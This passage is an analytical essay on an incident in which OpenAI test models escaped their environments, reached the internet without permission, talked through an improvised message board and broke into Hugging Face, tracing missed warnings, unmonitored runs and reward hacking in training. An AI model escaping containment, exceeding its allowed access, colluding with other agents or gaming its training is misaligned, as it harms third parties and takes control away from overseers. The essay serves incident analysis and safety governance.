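|---|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring tests of its newest models properly | Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly |
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
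| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents' activity had disrupted an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, the next day, linked the activity to Hugging Face |

The first row comes from a New York Times report, which appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw the messages, which are good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes only from the employees, who spoke anonymously. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), staff had raised security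 concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some of its development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times report. The reply reported there doesn't explain what happened to the two employees' emails.

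This warning was right about the weakness, though any large company also gets warnings that come to nothing, and the correct ones look obvious afterwards. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. OpenAI concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

Nobody had to break a rule for the tests to go unmonitored. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and the internal use of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. A reviewer who compared the company's practice with that policy might have found full compliance, because the policy left out the work that proved dangerous.

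The response of 5 July has a similar flaw. The security team closed the hole, removed exposed passwords and restored the service, as it should after a break-in. But these steps did not change the models' behavior, and by 8 July the models had found new ways out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that even after the Hugging Face break-in, the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

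Staff may also have become used to such escapes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had left their test environments before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". It also cites four people who told Reuters that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If most alerts seem routine, on-call staff are unlikely to recognize an alert that isn't routine.

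If each of the four opportunities before the break-in had an independent 50% chance of leading OpenAI to stop the tests, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. A common cause, such as schedule pressure or having nobody assigned to connect the signals, is a likelier explanation than four separate instances of bad luck. But the public mostly hears about cases where every safeguard failed. In the same period, OpenAI did stop another internal deployment that had escaped its test environment, so some of its checks worked.

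### Where the gate stood

OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, to customers. It had test results, a previous model for comparison and some time before the launch. On 27 June, on-call staff had to decide whether to interrupt a running test, apparently without knowing what another team had seen in May. Holding back the finished model would have left OpenAI without a product, but waiting during a test also delayed its work toward one.

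A safety check before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It did the damage while OpenAI was measuring what its models could do. Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A shared standard that applied only to products would also miss such models, so labs need a safety check before dangerous tests begin and a rule for stopping them.

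OpenAI has since started writing such rules, which are meant to specify when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The restart rule could have made a difference on 5 July if the person responsible had also received the observations from May.

OpenAI now also monitors all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has changed its training too, because the problem began there. During one training run, models increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI now wants to reward models that recognize a broken or impossible task and stop. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

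Outsiders still don't know why the early warnings had so little effect. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The employees' emails, the observations in May and the decisions of 27 June and 5 July fall outside those dates. OpenAI's own account covers the later warnings, but thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found too little self-reflection in it about decision making and safety culture.

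It therefore remains unclear whether the on-call staff ignored an instruction to stop the test, followed a bad instruction or had none. A lab that wanted to learn from the incident would need to know which, because stricter enforcement would help if the staff ignored a good instruction but would lead to the same decision next time if they followed a bad one.
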